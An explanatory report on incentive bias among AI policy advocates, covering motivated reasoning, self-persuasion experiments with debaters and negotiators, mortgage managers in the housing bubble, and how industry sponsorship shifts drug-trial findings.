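# How funding, careers and social rewards can bias advocates' beliefs about the safety of AI policies

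## What incentive bias is and how it differs from lying, selection and disagreement

Incentive bias is the part of a belief that would change if the believer's rewards changed while the evidence stayed the same. People have long worried about it in doctors who take money from drug companies and in scientists who take money from tobacco companies. In AI policy, the worry is about advocates, the people and organisations (including companies) that work to get a particular policy adopted. Advocates usually believe their policy is safe, and their income, careers and friendships may depend on that belief.

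A hypothetical nonprofit with fifteen staff campaigns for an international treaty to pause the development of the most capable AI systems. Its donors give because they want the treaty. Its staff have spent years learning how such a treaty would work, a skill hardly anyone else is hiring for, and most of their friends work on the same campaign or a similar one. A legislator asks the director whether a pause is safe, since it could drive the research into secret laboratories or give the lead to whichever country cheats. The director thinks about it, says a pause is safe, and gives her reasons. She isn't lying, but the legislator has no time to check those reasons and would like to know how much her answer depends on them and how much on the donors, careers and friends.

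The legislator would have the same problem with advocates of policies other than a treaty, such as a company whose value depends on building powerful AI carefully, or a trade group whose members earn more when governments regulate less.

### The camps, and what "safe" means

McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices, not two sides. For the question of incentives, five camps matter most:

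- Pause or treaty: governments should halt or cap the most advanced AI development until scientists broadly agree that it can go on safely.
- Binding regulation: the law should impose safety requirements on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.
- Safety-minded frontier development: careful companies should stay at the front, because otherwise careless ones will be there alone.
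- Open weights: developers should publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run, inspect and change it.
- Light regulation: governments should add few rules specific to AI.

An organisation can sit in more than one camp. Anthropic builds frontier models and also helps to pay for campaigns for binding rules.

All five camps make some kind of safety argument. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a field guide to the groups active in US AI politics, describes the beliefs of two rival campaign networks. Public First believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so frontier developers need binding rules now. Leading the Future believes that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China, so it presumably sees a Chinese lead as the larger danger. The open-weights camp made its case in a July 2026 open letter, in which Microsoft and its co-signatories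 listed "mitigate risk" among the benefits of open weights. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes their argument that relying only on closed models isn't inherently safe either, since intruders can breach them. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared the letter, Fortune (2026) quoted the claim that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity".

This report uses one definition of "safe" so that such claims can be compared. A policy is safe if it lowers the risk of catastrophe after accounting for practical constraints and side effects. A practical constraint is anything that could stop the policy from working as designed, such as political opposition, weak enforcement, evasion or competition.

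A made-up example shows how much a judgement about safety can depend on a constraint. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent without a pause and 4 per cent if every country complies with one. If some countries evade the pause, the risk is 12 per cent, because the work goes on in secret. The pause then lowers the overall risk only if the chance of full compliance is above 25 per cent. Two people may agree about everything except that chance. If one puts it at 30 per cent, she gets an overall risk of 9.6 per cent and calls the pause safe. If the other puts it at 20 per cent, he gets 10.4 per cent and calls it unsafe.

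### A test with the evidence held fixed

The definition of incentive bias is a counterfactual, and it's worth writing out. Let b(E, R) be the probability that a person gives to some claim when the available evidence is E and her rewards are R. Let R₀ be a set of rewards that don't depend on what she concludes. Her incentive bias on that claim is

b(E, R) − b(E, R₀).

Suppose the director puts the chance of full compliance at 30 per cent. If her salary, next job and friendships had been secure whatever she concluded, she would have put it at 20 per cent. Her incentive bias is ten percentage points, which on the numbers above is enough to turn "unsafe" into "safe".

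To test whether rewards have biased an advocate's belief, we should hold fixed the evidence she could have read, not just the evidence she did read, because rewards can influence what she reads. They might lead her to avoid a report on how countries evade treaties, even if she reasons well from everything else. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) calls this strategic ignorance. In one of its examples, many people at risk of Huntington's disease refuse a test that is free, accurate and available anonymously.

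Bias in this sense also differs from error. If the true chance of compliance is 35 per cent, the director's rewards have moved her estimate closer to the truth. Someone with no stake in the policy can still be badly wrong about it.

We can't observe what the director would believe if she had different donors, so we don't know how large her bias is. Experimenters can come closer to measuring this kind of bias because they can assign stakes at random. In one study that Bénabou and Tirole describe, Mayraz assigned people to be "farmers" or "bakers" and asked them to forecast the price at which they would later trade. People tended to forecast prices that favored them, and their forecasts varied with the amount of money at stake.

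### Motivated reasoning

A reward can shape a person's belief without the person noticing. The usual explanation is motivated reasoning, which means searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. In the standard account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda separates two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and tend to use the methods that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer and tend to use the methods most likely to produce it.

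But people can't simply believe what they like. On Kunda's account, they try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. Bias enters as they search memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want. They don't notice that these are only part of what they know, and they end up with what Kunda, borrowing a phrase from other psychologists, calls an "illusion of objectivity". With a different goal, they would probably have recalled different facts. Asked about cheating, the director thinks of treaties that held, while a lobbyist against the treaty, with the same education, thinks of treaties that failed. Both can describe their reasoning honestly and still leave out this selective search.

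Kunda also describes a limit to this mechanism. When the evidence against a conclusion is overwhelming, wanting it to be true does little to make a person believe it. The effect should therefore be largest on questions where a competent person could make a respectable case for either side, such as what an untried AI policy would do.

The economists Bénabou and Tirole add an explanation of why people would do this to themselves. Their model has three dates. At the first, a person receives a good or bad signal. At the second, she acts and lives with her beliefs. At the third, she learns the truth and receives the payoff. If the signal is bad, she can record it as bad, decide well and face a grim prospect in the meantime. Or she can record it as good, feel better and work harder in the meantime, and suffer the consequences of her mistakes at the end. A rosy belief also helps her persuade others,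 since someone who is convinced is more convincing, and being convincing is close to a job requirement for an advocate.

The model implies that people adjust their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad, and Bénabou and Tirole cite a study of college students that fits this. Wiswall and Zafar asked students what graduates earned and what they expected to earn themselves, then told them what graduates actually earned. Students who had guessed too low raised their own expected earnings by $347 for every $1,000 of error, while those who had guessed too high cut theirs by only $159.

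This also implies that people distort a belief more when being wrong does them little personal harm. Voting is the usual example, because one voter almost never decides an election. Most advocates of AI policies seem to be in a similar position. One advocate's mistake about compliance rarely decides whether a treaty passes, and the consequences may be years away, but an advocate who publicly doubts the policy could suffer for it within the week.

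Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people much from incentive bias. Bénabou and Tirole report work by Kahan and colleagues in which the people who scored highest on tests of reflection and numeracy made fewer self-serving errors on neutral questions but more on charged ones, such as climate change and gun control. If that carries over to AI, an advocate's expertise is no reassurance that she is free of this bias. Bénabou and Tirole also treat anger at being challenged as a sign of a protected belief, but that sign seems weak here, because someone who honestly believes a policy is needed to prevent human extinction has an ordinary reason to get angry.

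### What else could explain the same answer

The legislator has heard one confident "yes". At least four things besides incentive bias could have produced it.

Strategic misrepresentation is a form of lying in which people knowingly overstate benefits or understate costs to win support. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) recall that tobacco and asbestos companies concealed research on the harms of their products for decades, and that Exxon had remarkably accurate predictions of global warming in the late 1970s and did not disclose them. In such cases the rewards changed what people said but not what they knew. A less overt case is an employee who privately agrees with a public call for a pause but doesn't sign it because she fears for her job. Lying and bias can also occur in the same organisation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues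 describe companies that publish true, favourable findings and withhold unfavourable ones. The scientist who wrote the favourable paper may be sincere, while the manager who chose what to publish knew that the full evidence was less favourable.

Or the "yes" might come from a selection effect, in which a group's beliefs reflect who gets hired, who gets funded and who stays, rather than anyone changing their mind. A campaign for a pause hires people who already think a pause is safe, so agreement among fifteen colleagues there is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifteen strangers.

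The director and her critics might also want different things. In an earlier version of the field guide, Gage describes a faction of "AI Populists" whose central question is who has power, not what AI will do. A member of that faction could accept every number in the pause example and still reject a policy that cut the risk by half a point but left AI in the hands of a few companies. Sometimes the two sides are answering different questions, since Gage notes that "safety" means extinction risk to one faction and bias and discrimination to another.

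Honest disagreement about evidence is the hardest of the three to tell from motivated reasoning. Kunda reports that in the 1970s critics reinterpreted all the research on motivated reasoning this way, arguing that people who drew self-serving conclusions might simply have found them more plausible given what they already believed. Some theorists concluded that no experiment could tell the two explanations apart. Suppose the director has studied arms control for ten years and dismisses a new report on evasion. She may be protecting her job, or she may be right to discount one weak study that contradicts a lot of earlier evidence.

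Later experiments made that conclusion look too pessimistic. In one that Bénabou and Tirole describe, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec had people predict a series of yes-or-no events, then gave them random stakes in the outcomes and asked again. People whose first prediction now meant a low payoff showed a significant tendency to reverse it. Their prior beliefs can't explain the reversal, because they abandoned those beliefs. So motivated belief is real, at least in a laboratory, but the critics' point still applies to whether it explains a particular advocate's answer.

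The explanations come apart when one asks what would happen if the rewards changed, and they call for different responses:

| Source of the "yes" | If the rewards changed and the evidence did not | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic misrepresentation | The statement changes, the private belief doesn't | Access to internal documents, protection for staff who speak out, penalties |
| Incentive bias | The belief itself moves | Pay and standing that don't hang on the answer, a second opinion from someone without the stake |
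| Selection effect | Current members keep their beliefs, but different people join over the years | Broader hiring and funding, hearing from people who left or never got in |
| Difference of values | Probably nothing | Open argument about aims, and in the end a vote |
| Honest disagreement | Nothing | Better evidence, predictions that somebody later scores |

A real advocate can be in several rows at once.

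### Conflicts of interest, and three channels

The legislator can establish that the director has a conflict of interest without measuring any bias. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare. The conflict exists whether or not it biases anybody's judgement.

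Under this definition, the common reply "I would never let that affect me" is irrelevant, and having a conflict of interest doesn't prove that someone is biased. The National Academies' committee chose it because outsiders can see who pays whom but usually can't find out a person's motives, and a serious attempt to do so would be intrusive and slow.

The medical idea of a conflict of interest doesn't transfer perfectly to campaigners. A campaigner doesn't owe the public the impartial judgement that a doctor owes a patient, since everyone knows which side she is on. The conflict becomes serious when she also acts as an expert on whether the policy is safe. Advocates in every AI policy camp do this routinely, partly because they are often the people who know most about the policy.

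The secondary interests the committee lists are financial gain, professional advancement, personal recognition, and favours to friends, family, students and colleagues. For AI advocates, these fall into three channels.

Financial incentives include salaries, shares, grants and donations. Giving the money away may not remove the incentive. An employee who has pledged her shares to charity won't get rich from them, but she still wants them to be worth a lot for the charity's sake.

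Career incentives include future jobs, promotion, and the value of a person's skills. The director could probably earn more elsewhere, but her ten years of work on treaty verification are worth most while governments are still considering a treaty.

Social reward covers friendship, esteem, and the sense of being on the right side. It reaches people who take no money, such as volunteers and people who post about AI in their spare time.

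Rules on conflicts of interest mostly deal with money. According to the committee, this is because money is easier to measure and regulate, not because it necessarily corrupts more. An outsider who forgets this will see an unpaid activist as disinterested, when she may have more to lose than a well-paid lobbyist who could change clients next month.

The channels can also reinforce each other inside a group. Bénabou and Tirole model an organisation whose members depend on one another's decisions. If my colleagues' refusal to face bad news makes a failure worse for me, the truth becomes more painful and I have more reason to deny it too, so denial spreads. This is most likely when members share a common fate with few ways out, and when the bad outcome is rare but terrible. Staff at a frontier developer with most of their wealth in its shares, and staff at a small campaign who couldn't easily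 work anywhere else, seem to fit that description. The support for the model comes from histories of disasters at places like NASA and Enron, so it gives a reason to investigate AI organisations but doesn't yet show that denial spreads this way in them.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an engineer leaves a highly paid job to campaign for binding regulation at a third of the salary. The pay cut is a good reason to think that money didn't bias the belief she held on the day she resigned. Career and social rewards still could have, since she may have gained standing and friends by moving. The pay cut also becomes weaker evidence with time. Bénabou and Tirole argue that the more a person has sunk into something she can't sell, the stronger her motive to believe in its future value, and that this belief makes her want to invest more. The lost salary is a sunk investment of this kind. They also describe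 self-signalling, in which people later treat their own choices as impartial evidence about the world: "I gave up all that money, so I must have had good reasons." The sacrifice that made her credible at the start can make it harder for her to change her mind five years later. Paying her more wouldn't fix that, but an easy and honourable way back to her old profession might.

An engineer concludes, while still a student, that the world is safer with careful companies at the front, and joins a frontier developer for that reason. When critics point to his shares, he correctly replies that the belief came first. Selection, not incentive bias, explains the belief he arrived with, but incentives could still keep it in place. Suppose that three years later a worrying result suggests that his company is speeding up a dangerous race. If he changes his mind less than he would have without the shares,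 the job and the colleagues, incentives are biasing him. Essays he wrote before joining can't show whether this has happened, though they give outsiders something to compare his later views with. If the company asked him to judge whether its next model was safe, paying him in cash instead of shares could reduce the risk of incentive bias, but it wouldn't change the fact that the company hired him, and many people like him, because they already agreed with it.

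Funding can mislead a whole field even if no researcher in it is biased. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) shows, with a real example, that this can happen when every researcher follows the evidence and none would change a belief for money. It can be enough that a funder supports only those who already think its favoured policy is safe.

Around 1980 cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and wanted to know whether patients lived longer, which takes years to find out. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether the irregular beats stopped, which takes days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers like Morganroth, who did not change their methods after receiving the money. The money let them publish more, so they wrote the textbooks and sat on the advisory panels, and their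 measure became the default even among researchers without company funding. When another early enthusiast, Roger Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs raised the death rate. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Many of the company-funded researchers helped lead that trial, which makes it unlikely that they were corrupt.

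Funding could still influence researchers unconsciously, so Holman and Bruner built a simulation that ruled this out. Twenty simulated researchers choose between no treatment, which succeeds half the time, and a drug that succeeds 45 per cent of the time. Their methods differ, and some make the drug look better than it is. In each round the researchers test whichever option they think is better, then update on their own and their neighbours' results by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of an existing researcher, most likely a productive one. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose methods make the drug look good enough. Even modest funding clearly lowered the chance that the group settled on the right answer, and more funding lowered it further. The effect disappeared when everyone started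 with the same methods, because the company could no longer select researchers whose methods favoured the drug more than others' did.

A simulation can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Still, this one assumes that researchers use a variety of methods and don't agree on which is right, which describes research on AI policy rather well. Nobody has a standard way to measure whether a pause or an open-weights rule is safe.

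To the legislator, this field would look exactly like one full of motivated reasoners, because in both the conclusions line up with the money. Yet disclosure forms and training in self-awareness would do nothing for its members, who have no bias to correct. Independent funding, the obvious remedy, can also backfire. In Holman and Bruner's analysis, a public funder that simply backs the most productive researchers makes the distortion worse, because it counts the trials that the company paid for, so the researchers the company favoured get public money as well. A foundation that chose AI policy groups by how much they had published would risk the same mistake.

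## How arguing for a policy changes what the advocate believes

Funding might change advocates' minds even if their donors don't care what they believe, because people who have to argue for a position may come to believe it. Economists who study this call it self-persuasion. The director of the pause campaign, for example, spends her working days explaining why a pause is safe. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, by contrast, money never changed the researchers' minds.

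It is hard to study how arguing for a policy changes the beliefs of working advocates, because most of them agreed with the policy before they took the job. If pause campaigners believe in pauses, we can't tell from that whether the belief or the job came first. We can find out only if someone else chooses the advocate's side, preferably at random.

### Debaters with randomly assigned sides

In each round of a debating competition, a draw assigns two teams to each side of a motion. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) reports field experiments at four international tournaments, two in person and two online, in which 473 debaters from 58 countries argued 19 motions. The debaters learn the motion, prepare for 15 minutes without looking anything up, and then debate for about an hour. They know that the draw is random, so their side gives them no evidence about who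 is right.

The debaters filled in a survey at the start of the tournament, another just before each debate, and a third straight after it, before they heard who had won. One motion was that the house "regrets the EU's introduction of the freedom of movement", and it shows what the three main measures were:

- Factual beliefs: how likely is it that a statement useful to one side is true? In this case the statement was that more than 35 per cent of UK respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK.
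- Confidence: how likely is it that a team supporting the motion will come first in at least half of the other debates on it in that round? The question leaves out the debater's own room, so it measures her faith in the case and not in her own skill.
- Attitudes: how would she divide up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one aligned with a side of the motion? Here that charity was ACT4FreeMovement, which campaigns for the free movement of EU citizens.

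Debaters could win a prize for accuracy on the first two questions. A debater who reported a probability r that a statement was true won with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if it was true and 1 − r² if it was false. This rule gives her the best chance of winning when she reports what she believes. If she thinks the statement is 60 per cent likely to be true, she has a 76 per cent chance of winning if she reports 60 per cent, but only 72 per cent if she reports 80.

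Before the draw, the two sides had the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, they didn't:

| Measure | Gap between the sides before the debate | The same gap in standard deviations | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 percentage points | 0.26 | 5.1 points |
| Confidence | 5.9 percentage points | 0.23 | 7.9 points (online only; 6.9 before) |
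| Attitudes | 0.10 of a step on a nine-step scale | 0.05 | 0.20 of a step |

The gap in attitudes before the debate was too small to distinguish from chance. The other two gaps were about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen supporter of the motion leans further towards it than a randomly chosen opponent about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no gap.

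These gaps are differences between people on opposite sides. Incentive bias is the difference between what an advocate believes and what she would believe if she had no stake, so it should be roughly half as large, or three to four points for factual beliefs. Consistent with this, the average factual belief of the tournaments' adjudicators, who had no side to defend, fell between those of the two sides.

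Across the three measures, Schwardmann and colleagues find an average effect of 0.18 standard deviations, about 21 per cent of the average in seven laboratory studies. They suspect that the laboratory effects are larger because journals prefer striking results and researchers choose topics with plenty of room for self-persuasion. At the tournaments, the effect on factual beliefs varied by motion. It was more than three times the average on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism. On another motion it was about as large as the average but in the opposite direction, so the debaters leaned away from the side they had to argue. The average is therefore not a reliable estimate of the effect in AI policy.

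### What did and didn't reduce the effect

Schwardmann and colleagues found no sign that an hour of hearing the other side brought people's views back together. The factual gap narrowed a little and the other two widened a little, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The experiment had a 79 per cent chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so it could easily have missed a smaller narrowing.

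Debaters at the online tournaments took in arguments from the other side, and the number they could list rose from 2.8 to 3.5. Factual beliefs also came to differ less between debaters whose politics fitted the motion and those whose politics didn't, with the gap falling from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that this gap shrank because many debaters were arguing against their own politics, whereas everybody had to keep defending the assigned side. When they asked the factual questions again on the second day of the online tournaments, the effect of the assigned side was still about 80 per cent of its size just after the debates.

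The online tournaments also randomly set the prize for accuracy at either 5 or 50 euros. The larger prize made no difference to factual beliefs. It reduced the gap in confidence from about nine points to five, but that could be chance. Even 50 euros is a weaker incentive than it sounds, because small exaggerations barely reduce the chance of winning. Overstating a belief by 20 points lowers that chance by four percentage points, an expected loss of 2 euros at the larger prize. Overstating it by four points leads to an expected loss of less than 10 cents. So the experiment doesn't show that people would keep a convenient belief if it cost them a lot.

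The debaters had little to lose by exaggerating, so some may also have just been posturing. One piece of evidence against this is that they reported a more even balance of arguments after the debate than before, which people unwilling to admit defeat would be unlikely to do. Only 19 per cent guessed roughly what the researchers were testing, and leaving them out didn't weaken the result.

The factual gap was about ten points among debaters with less than the median number of years in debating and about four points among the more experienced. The two groups hardly differed in confidence. Experience was not randomly assigned, so the smaller factual gap may instead arise because people who are less prone to self-persuasion stay in debating longer.

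The debating community knows that arguing for a side changes what debaters believe, but knowing this doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. Schwardmann and colleagues paid the online adjudicators, mostly experienced debaters themselves, to predict how far apart the two sides would be. The adjudicators predicted a gap of 10.5 points on factual beliefs, when the actual gap was 7.8, and were almost exactly right about the gap in confidence.

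### Why arguing might change a belief

Schwardmann and colleagues test two explanations. One is that debaters look harder for arguments on their own side, forget that they did, and then mistake the arguments they found for a fair sample. Searching this way is sensible for someone who has 15 minutes to prepare and wants to win. Just before the debate, the average debater could list almost one more argument for her own side than for the other. The researchers estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14 per cent of the effect on factual beliefs, 44 per cent of the effect on confidence and 58 per cent of the effect on attitudes, which leaves a lot unexplained, especially for factual beliefs.

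The other explanation is that belief is useful, as Bénabou and Tirole also argue. Adjudicators gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose beliefs at the start of the tournament happened to fit the side they later drew, but the evidence for this is weak (p < 0.10). A laboratory experiment gives the explanation more support. In *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), Schwardmann and van der Weele had people bet on their own performance in an intelligence test. People who knew that they could earn money by persuading others of their ability became about six percentage points more confident in it. The experimenters also raised some people's confidence directly, and those people were more persuasive.

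Both explanations could be true, and the tournament results can't distinguish between them. If the pause campaign director's beliefs drift because she spends her time on one side's arguments, she could correct some of the drift by giving the other side's arguments equal time. But if conviction makes her better at her job, her employer has a reason not to correct it, and may even promote the most convinced staff.

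### Negotiators and paid advisers

The debaters had to recall or invent their arguments, but in a series of bargaining experiments both sides were given the same file and still came to different conclusions. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave pairs of MBA students 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. They randomly made one student the plaintiff, suing for $100,000, and the other the defendant. The pair had half an hour to settle, and every five minutes of delay cost each of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, which counted towards their course grades. If they didn't settle, a judge's ruling would apply. Before negotiating, each student guessed what the judge had awarded, with a reward for a close guess.

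The judge had awarded $30,560. In the 26 pairs who negotiated without further instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses of the award were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants', and 35 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. When participants first listed the weaknesses of their own case, the gap fell to under $5,000. In earlier experiments by the same group, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

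The bias also depends on when people learn which side they are on. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer told some people their side before they read the case and others only afterwards. Those who knew their side while reading disagreed more in their guesses. Everyone had a side and a stake by the time they guessed, so the timing wouldn't have mattered if people had merely shaded their guesses to suit their side. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) concludes that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. The effect of timing was about one standard deviation in the original experiment and about half that in a 2019 replication by Hippel and Hoeppner, so the original figure was probably too high.

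*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern with money. Participants advised a client on which of two investments to choose, and earned a commission that depended on their recommendation. Those who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments were more likely to give biased advice than those who learned about it afterwards. The commission was equally tempting to both groups, but an adviser who has already judged one investment to be worse finds it harder to persuade herself that she is recommending it honestly. In their survey of the laboratory work, Schwardmann and colleagues report that, among 900 online participants, learning about the commission first raised the share of advisers who said they believed the client would prefer the commissioned investment by 34 percentage points. The advisers had no financial reason to answer truthfully,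 so the figure may include some face-saving.

A smaller experiment by Chen and Gesche, which Schwardmann and colleagues also include, avoids this problem. Advisers were 17 percentage points more likely to choose an investment for themselves after a commission had given them a reason to recommend it.

Most AI advocates are like the people who learned their side early. A new analyst at a trade group that favors light regulation, or at a campaign for binding rules, knows what her employer wants before she reads her first report on how such rules have worked elsewhere.

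### Did mortgage managers believe in the housing market?

The stakes in all these experiments were small, and the roles lasted hours at most. In the US housing bubble, careers and large sums of money were at stake. Before the crash of 2007–2009, Wall Street firms bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors. Many people later assumed that the sellers knew house prices would collapse. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this assumption by looking at what the sellers did with their own homes.

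"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" used public records to trace the property deals of 400 mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business from 2000 to 2010. Most of the managers came from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. The comparison groups were 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practise property law. A manager who expected a crash should have sold property between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more.

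The managers did neither. In 2005 they bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones at a rate of 12 purchases per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. Only the difference from the analysts was statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues also compared how each person's property dealings turned out with how they would have done by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. On this measure the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Among the managers, those on the sell side, who issued the securities, did six points worse than those on the buy side, who invested in them.

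The sell-side result fits self-persuasion, since those managers had to convince buyers. But they weren't randomly assigned to their jobs, and people who were already optimistic about housing may have been drawn to selling mortgage securities. The managers also had more money to spend. Their average income at purchase was $92,000 higher in the boom than before it, while the analysts' was $58,000 higher. Cheng and colleagues checked for several such differences and found little sign that the managers were buying more cautiously relative to their incomes, but the income data are rough. They also couldn't see whether managers had bet against housing in other ways.

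The purchases also don't show what the managers thought of the riskiest loans. Lawsuits later uncovered emails in which people who worked on mortgage securities called those securities garbage. Someone could think a particular product was bad and still believe that house prices in general would keep rising.

Even so, the study makes it hard to explain the whole episode as lying, because many of these people apparently believed in the market enough to put their own money into it. Similarly, if an engineer keeps all her savings in a frontier developer's shares because she trusts its safety plans, her investment is good evidence that she is sincere but much weaker evidence that she is right about the plans.

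### From debaters to professional advocates

None of these experiments measured the effect in AI advocates, so its size in them is unknown. There are reasons to expect it to be either larger or smaller than in debaters.

Debaters draw a new side every few hours, but the director has argued for one side for years, so her stock of arguments is probably far more lopsided than any a debater can build up in 15 minutes. She also chose her side. A debater who loses faith in her case can say it was assigned to her, but the director would have to admit that she had made a mistake, perhaps to the people who followed her into the campaign. But because she already believed in the policy when she chose it, she may have had less room to become more convinced. Self-persuasion might mostly keep her from changing her mind when she should.

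Professional advocates also know their subject. A debater may have no idea what share of British people dislike the Schengen area, so arguing a side can easily sway their guess. An expert on treaties knows how many inspectors a treaty has and which countries signed it. But nobody can look up whether an untried policy would be safe. That question is closer to judging the overall strength of a case, and experienced debaters did no better at that than beginners. Experienced negotiators don't seem immune to bias either. Babcock and colleagues cite their own field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards, which linked self-serving judgements to failed talks.

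Critics might help more than the tournaments suggest. Debates reward winning, and Schwardmann and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to settings where people are trying to agree. For an advocate, spending a month writing a joint paper with an opponent is very different from debating them for an hour on television.

Secure funding wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. If a donor guaranteed the director's salary for life but her job was to argue for a pause, she would still spend her days collecting reasons for one. A frontier developer's lobbyist and a volunteer who defends open weights online every evening also collect reasons for one side.

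Even a small effect can matter when a judgement is close. In the earlier example, a pause lowered the risk of catastrophe only if the chance of full compliance was above 25 per cent. Suppose the director would have put that chance at 23 per cent without having to argue about it. Suppose also that arguing for a pause raises her estimate by 3.5 points, about as much as arguing moved the average debater on factual questions. She would then say 26.5 per cent and call the pause safe. The same shift wouldn't have changed her answer if she had started at 10 or 60 per cent.

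## What funding does to research findings in other fields

Even an advocate whose own reasoning is unbiased relies on other people's research, and its funding may have influenced the findings. If she gives a legislator reports on why a pause in AI development is safe, the legislator would want to know whether research paid for by other funders would have reached the same conclusions. Medicine and education have better evidence than AI policy does on how funding affects findings, because different funders in those fields often pay to test the same product.

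A funder can influence what ends up in such a stack by at least five routes. These examples are made up:

- Choice of question: a frontier developer pays for research on how well its safety methods work, but not on whether its own progress makes its rivals hurry.
- Design: a group that favours open weights tests whether people could misuse a model, but recruits only people with little technical skill.
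- Suppression: a pause campaign commissions four reports on compliance and publishes the most encouraging one.
- Interpretation: a trade group finds that voluntary safety commitments had mixed results, and its summary calls them a success.
- Survival: donors who want binding rules renew their grants to institutes whose results support such rules. Those institutes grow and train the next researchers, while others close.

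Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe most of these routes in their 2025 paper on the tech industry and note that companies can use them without fraud.

Suppressing unfavourable reports can bias the published evidence even when every report is honest. Suppose the campaign's four reports are honest, independent estimates of the chance that every country complies with a pause. The estimates follow a bell curve around the right figure, 20 per cent, with a standard deviation of five points. A single report has about a 16 per cent chance of exceeding 25 per cent, the level at which a pause became safe in the earlier example. If the campaign publishes only the most encouraging of the four, that report has about a 50 per cent chance of exceeding it.

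### Drug trials

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. Lundh and colleagues (2017) brought much of it together in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published by Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence. It pools 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by the maker of a drug or device with studies that had other sponsors. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

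Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 other studies found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones did. They graded the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. For side effects, which are closer to the question of whether an AI policy is safe, they had only four papers, and the interval (0.64 to 2.93) was too wide to show whether sponsored studies differed from others.

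On the standard checks, the sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients at random and keeping track of them, and better at blinding, which means hiding from patients and doctors who gets which treatment. A legislator who checked each study's methods against the usual list would therefore miss the problem. The conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers), so interpretation seems to be part of the problem.

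Companies may get more favorable results because their products are better. They can choose which trials to pay for, and have little reason to pay for many that they expect to go badly. They can also test their drug against a weak alternative. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. The Cochrane figures pool trials of different products, so they can't separate these explanations from bias.

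### The same drugs with different sponsors

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same pair of drugs that had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials of it against Prozac, a rival's drug. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three that Wyeth didn't fund.

Three trials are very few, so Oostrom applied the method to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. On average, a drug scored 0.35 standard deviations above the placebo or the least effective drug in its trial. The same drug, tested against the same competitor, scored 0.17 standard deviations higher when its maker was involved, which is about half of that average. Oostrom also found that the objection is partly right, because companies do test more effective drugs, and they also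 pick worse competitors. But the gap remains when both are held fixed.

Differences in researchers' skill can't easily explain the gap either. When rival companies funded all the trials of the same pair of drugs, the sponsorship effect was 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 in comparisons that included trials without a sponsor. Skill might produce cleaner trials, but it wouldn't make a drug look better when its maker funds the trial and worse when a competitor does.

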